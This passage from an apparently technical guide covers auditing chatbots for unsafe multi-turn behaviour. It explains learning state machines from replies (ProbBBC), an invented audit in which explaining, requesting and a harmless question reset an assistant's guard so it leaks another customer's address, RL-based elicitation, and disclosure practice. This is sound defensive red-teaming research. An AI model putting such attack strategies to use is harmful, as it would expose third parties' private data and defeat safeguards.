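When replies are random, one run can't confirm or refute a path. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023) adapted the method to this case as ProbBBC, in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*. Its learner is L\*MDP, the algorithm from the section on random answers. A strategy chooses each message based on the replies so far, and the model checker finds the strategy most likely to produce the bad event in the learned machine, along with that probability.

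ProbBBC then runs the strategy many times on the real system. The strategy depends on the system's current state, which nobody can observe, so the program follows the real replies through the learned machine and uses the machine's state instead. If the bad event occurs significantly more or less often than predicted, the program looks for the shortest history after which the real replies differ from the machine's predictions, and the learner uses that history to refine the machine. Otherwise, the program tries random inputs before it accepts the machine.

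The researchers tested ProbBBC on simulated systems whose true probabilities they could calculate. They compared it with ProbBlackReach, a 2019 method that learns passively from runs that mostly follow the best strategy found so far. The table shows how often the best strategies produced the target event, averaged over 20 repetitions. A step is one input.

| System and target event | True maximum | ProbBBC | ProbBlackReach | ProbBBC without strategy tests | Steps |
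|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine, top prize | 51.0% | 50.7% | 48.0% | 3.0% | 15 million |
| MQTT message server, crash | 81.5% | 80.8% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 3 million |
| TCP network server, crash | 77.1% | 76.8% | 77.1% | 1.9% | 1.2 million |
| Robot on a small map, goal | 61.8% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 61.6% | 4 million |
| Robot on a larger map, goal | 67.1% | 67.2% | 6.8% | 10.0% | 1.5 million |
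| Coin-tossing protocol, finish | 25.0% | 25.1% | 21.8% | 11.3% | 4 million |

ProbBBC's average was above 97.5% of the true maximum in all 24 combinations of system and time limit, while ProbBlackReach fell short in 11 of them. ProbBlackReach probably got stuck because it kept collecting data about a strategy that was good but not the best. Testing the strategy on the real system was essential in several cases. Without it, ProbBBC had only random tests to correct the learned state machine, and on the TCP server it found almost none of the danger.

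One variant of the slot machine showed the player less detail, with 12 possible outputs instead of 31. ProbBBC did at least as well on this variant under most time limits, and the machines it learned had about 50 states instead of 160, because many of the hidden differences didn't affect later outcomes. Coarse reply labels can therefore help an audit if they don't hide a difference that matters later, such as the one between flat and inviting refusals in the earlier example.

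The number of steps is the main obstacle for chatbots. Even 1.2 million steps would fill 150,000 conversations of eight turns. But the researchers ran the method until its estimates settled, while an audit can stop as soon as it has confirmed a path the shop needs to fix. ProbBlackReach often improved faster at the start, so if an audit can run only a small number of conversations, it may make sense to begin greedily and explore more widely later.

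### An invented audit

Suppose the shop sorts messages to its assistant into six types. Three are ordinary: delivery questions, refund requests and complaints. The fourth, h, is a harmless question about the shop. In the fifth, e, the user explains that they are acting for another customer, and in the sixth, x, they ask for that customer's address. The judge labels replies as complied, partial or refused. A reply is unsafe if it complies with x, while a partial reply to x only explains how the other customer can look up her own details. Each conversation has at most eight turns and ends early if the assistant gives an unsafe reply.

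The assistant answers everything except x normally, and the three ordinary types never change its state. The rest of its behaviour is as follows:

| State | Reply to x | Effect of e | Effect of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, new conversation | 1% complied; 99% refused, go to G | go to E | stay in N |
| E, explanation accepted | 10% complied; 30% partial, stay in E; 60% refused, go to G | stay in E | stay in E |
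| G, on guard | 100% refused, stay in G | stay in G | go to N |

The learner first compares replies to single messages. States N and G have refusal rates of 99% and 100%, which are too close to separate, so the first machine merges them. In that machine, a user can recover from a refusal by explaining again. The best strategy seems to be to explain, make the request, and repeat the explanation after every refusal. The machine predicts an unsafe answer in about 38% of eight-turn conversations.

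On the real assistant, the same strategy succeeds about 14% of the time, because a second explanation has no effect in G. This gap is easy to see with 185 conversations, the sample size from the section on random answers. The shortest history that explains the gap is e, x, e, where the assistant refused x. After this history, the machine predicts that 40% of replies to the next x will be partial or complied, but the assistant always refuses.

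The learner therefore separates G from N. When it tries the six message types in G, it finds that a harmless question leads back to N. The new machine predicts a maximum of 30%, and the real assistant matches it. The audit had to learn only that refunds and complaints don't lead anywhere relevant.

### Four questions for the learned machine

**What is the highest probability of an unsafe answer within eight turns?** The program works backwards from the end of the conversation. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability from state s with k turns left, and V₀(s) = 0. Then

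V_k(s) = maxₐ [u(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_(k−1)(s′)],

where u(s, a) is the probability that message a gets an unsafe answer at once, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the conversation continues in state s′. For example, with two turns left in E, the best choice is to make the request. This gives 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0 = 13%, because a partial answer leaves time for another attempt and a refusal doesn't. From a new conversation, the results are:

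| Turns allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 1.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 20.4% | 23.9% | 25.9% | 30.0% |

There are 1,679,616 possible sequences of eight messages, but the calculation compares only six messages in three states at each of eight turns. Testing only single messages would have given a risk of 1%.

**What are the fewest turns that lead to an unsafe answer?** In a deterministic machine, the program checks every one-message path, then every two-message path, and so on until it finds an unsafe answer. If replies are random, the question must specify a minimum probability of reaching an unsafe answer. Here, one message is enough if any chance counts. The table shows that a 10% chance takes two turns, 20% takes five and 25% takes seven.

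**Does caution end after a harmless question?** In the learned machine it does, through the arrow from G to N. To check this on the assistant, the experimenter sends e and then x after three histories: a new conversation, a refused x, and a refused x followed by h. The assistant should refuse the final request 60%, 100% and 60% of the time. Comparing these refusal rates takes far fewer conversations than comparing the rates of unsafe answers, which should be 10%, 0% and 10%. Alergia's test at α = 0.05 can detect an observed gap of 40 points with 47 conversations per history, but needs 738 for a gap of ten. If the first and third histories give similar rates, the experimenter can report how large a remaining effect the audit would probably have detected, but can't conclude that the effect is zero.

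**Do two versions of the assistant differ?** The program follows both learned machines in parallel and searches for the shortest history after which their predicted replies differ by more than a chosen margin. Suppose that in a new version, the assistant stays on guard after a harmless question. The highest probability over eight turns drops from 30% to 14%, but every test of one or two messages gives the same result as in the old version. The first large difference appears in the four-message conversation x, h, e, x. The experimenter would run this conversation on both versions to confirm the difference. Running the old version's most dangerous strategy on the new one is also useful, but it shows only whether that strategy still works, and the new version may have a different weakness.

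### What the audit can claim

The learner chose its final strategy because it looked dangerous in the data, so the experimenter should measure it again in fresh conversations. Suppose 60 out of 200 end in an unsafe answer, and a person reads all 60 transcripts and finds no mistakes by the judge. The 95% confidence interval for the strategy's success rate is then about 24% to 37%.

This is a finding about the real assistant, and it holds even if the rest of the learned machine is wrong. It also gives a lower limit on the worst case, because another strategy might succeed more often. It doesn't measure how often ordinary customers cause such an answer, since few of them would follow this strategy.

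If the learned machine contains no dangerous path, the evidence of safety is much weaker. The learner may have wrongly merged two different states, which can hide a real path as well as create a false one. The danger may also depend on a message outside the six types, or on a ninth turn. Shijubo and colleagues prove that ProbBBC eventually learns the correct machine, but only under the assumptions that L\*MDP already needs, including unlimited sampling. The certified bounds in the previous section are meant to provide the missing guarantee, but they also need strong assumptions. A careful report would state that the audit found no strategy with a success rate above, for example, 5%, and give the message types, the number of turns and the number of conversations it tried.

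### Searching without a machine

An auditor who only wants an example of an unsafe answer can skip the machine and train a program to find one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, compared three ways of generating test conversations:

- Static tests come from existing collections or from a language model that knows the goal but never interacts with the target.
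- Offline methods learn from a fixed set of earlier conversations with the target. Here the set contained 140,000 conversations.
- Online methods try messages on the target and learn from the results by reinforcement learning, which makes successful messages more likely.

With a few thousand queries for each of three goals, the online methods made the target retract a correct answer in 45% of test cases, ignore a preference the user had stated in 19%, and produce harmful text in 77%, averaged over five open models. These averages use the better result for each model from generating either one message or two. The offline method averaged 10% for retracting a correct answer and 13% for producing harmful text, and it never made the target ignore a stated preference.

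Static tests became outdated quickly. On the first goal, an existing collection still succeeded in 20.6% of cases on one older model, but in at most 1.4% on the four newer ones. The second goal was an exception, which the overall averages don't show. The existing tests succeeded there in 35% to 40% of cases on three of the five models, well above the online methods, although this test set had only 20 cases.

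The search uses a few thousand queries, compared with millions of steps for ProbBBC. It also writes its own messages, so it can find a weakness that six fixed message types would miss. But in a separate experiment with one model, its success rate fell as conversations grew from one generated message to three. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because more turns make it harder to tell which message helped, and because the program starts out preferring direct approaches. This would make it harder to find the shop's eight-turn strategy, which includes messages that gain nothing by themselves.

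The online methods also tended to settle on one pattern that worked, which is enough to prove that a problem exists but not to map the ways of reaching it. Failing to find a second pattern is only weak evidence that none exists, and the shop can't use the search to learn whether the chatbot's caution ends after a harmless question. The online methods need new training for each new goal, whereas the shop can answer all four questions above with the same learned machine and needs new conversations only to confirm the answers.

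The two approaches work well together. If the search finds an unsafe answer, the experimenter can translate the conversation into the six message types and compare the answer with the state machine's prediction. A clear disagreement gives the learner a counterexample. If the conversation doesn't fit the six types, the audit needs a new type.

### Fewest turns or simplest words

A conversation with the fewest turns may still take a user more effort than one with more turns. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024) measures effort by the user's text. The first measure, conversational length, is the total length of the user's messages. The second, conversational complexity, is the length of the shortest program that could generate those messages, given the conversation so far. The risk measure for a particular harmful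 output is the minimum over all conversations that lead to it.

No algorithm can compute this minimum in general. The researchers estimated the complexity of a given conversation from the probabilities that a language model assigned to the user's words, so predictable messages count as simple. They illustrated the difference with three conversations that lead to the same harmful answer:

| Conversation | User messages | Length in bits | Estimated complexity in bits |
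|---|---|---|---|
| long fictional story | 1 | 2,224 | 352 |
| short coded text | 1 | 128 | 134 |
| two plain sentences | 2 | 504 | 115 |

Ranking conversations by number of turns puts the plain one last, but ranking them by complexity puts it first, as the one an ordinary person could most easily come up with. In about 40,000 recorded attempts to draw out harmful replies, successful conversations tended to be longer and more complex than failed ones, though the two groups overlapped a lot. The simplest successful conversation in such a collection gives only an upper limit on the minimum complexity needed to succeed, because a simpler one that works may not have been tried.

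A learned machine makes it easy to calculate the fewest turns needed to reach an unsafe answer, but the calculation treats all messages of the same type as equally easy to write. An auditor could instead weight each arrow by the estimated complexity of its message. A standard shortest-path program would then find the route to an unsafe answer with the lowest total complexity in the machine, though only for the wordings the experimenter had used.

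### When a new conversation is not a fresh start

All these calculations assume that every conversation begins in N. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls an assistant's persistent memory "a privileged state variable" because it can change behaviour in later sessions. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether stored information about a user affects answers on an unrelated subject. If the shop's assistant remembers that a user once asked for someone's address, the next conversation may start in G.

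Anthropic may also temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove them after a period with few or no violations, according to *Our Approach to User Safety*. If an audit triggers these filters, the learner might add states that don't exist to account for the extra refusals. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists repeated violations as a reason to ban an account, so an auditor should get permission first.

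Where possible, the experimenter should turn memory off and spread the work over several accounts agreed with the provider. Running the histories in random order prevents a gradual change from affecting only one of them. Repeating one fixed conversation throughout the audit also helps, because if its refusal rate rises on a used account but not on a new one, the resets are failing.

The audit also needs to label filter blocks, such as those that Anthropic reports with the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy", separately from the model's own refusals, because the shop can rewrite its assistant's instructions but not the provider's filter. An assistant that seems safe only because of a filter may also become unsafe if the provider adjusts that filter.

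### Updates during the audit

If a provider updates an assistant during an audit, the audit mixes data from two different assistants. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They detected nine likely changes across 14 services at the provider Fireworks, or 2.2 per service per year. If changes come at a constant rate, a month-long audit of one of these services would have a 17% chance of including a change. At another provider, Chutes, the rate was 0.8 per service per year, which gives a chance of about 6%.

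Their method sends a single letter and records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so a statistical test compares their averages from two periods. In experiments, the test could detect a model change as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

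For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model then visibly changes how often each token appears. These prompts must be found separately for each service. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using the same set of prompts for every service.

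New hardware can trigger an alarm from such a monitor even if refusals haven't changed, and a harmless prompt may not reveal a change in a safety filter. The experimenter should also repeat the conversations that separate the known states, such as x, h, e, x, and save the date with every transcript. If the results of these conversations change, the learner should keep the data from before and after the change separate, and the auditor should confirm any dangerous strategy again on the current version.

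### Who should hold the map

The shortest path to an unsafe answer in a learned machine is also a set of instructions for getting one. The full machine is more sensitive than a single bad transcript, because someone whose first path stops working can look up another. The machine and the confirmed transcripts should therefore go first to those who can fix the problem. In the invented audit, these are the model's provider and the shop, which controls the assistant's instructions and its access to customer records. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages list public vulnerability reporting and a bug bounty programme for model safety, either of which might be a way to report such findings.

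The shop and the provider both have reasons to play down a bad result, so an independent auditor should keep a copy of the result and repeat the dangerous conversations after the fix. If the shop doesn't act, the auditor may need to inform a regulator, especially when the unsafe answer exposes other people's data.

Until the fix is in place, the public report can give the message categories, the number of conversations, the highest confirmed probability and the number of turns, but leave out the order and wording of the messages. Other researchers can't check a machine they haven't seen, and an attacker with a few thousand queries may find the path anyway, but publishing the machine would save every attacker that work while the path is still open. Once the repeated tests show that the path no longer works, the auditor can publish the old machine, after checking that the provider's other customers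 aren't still exposed to the same weakness.
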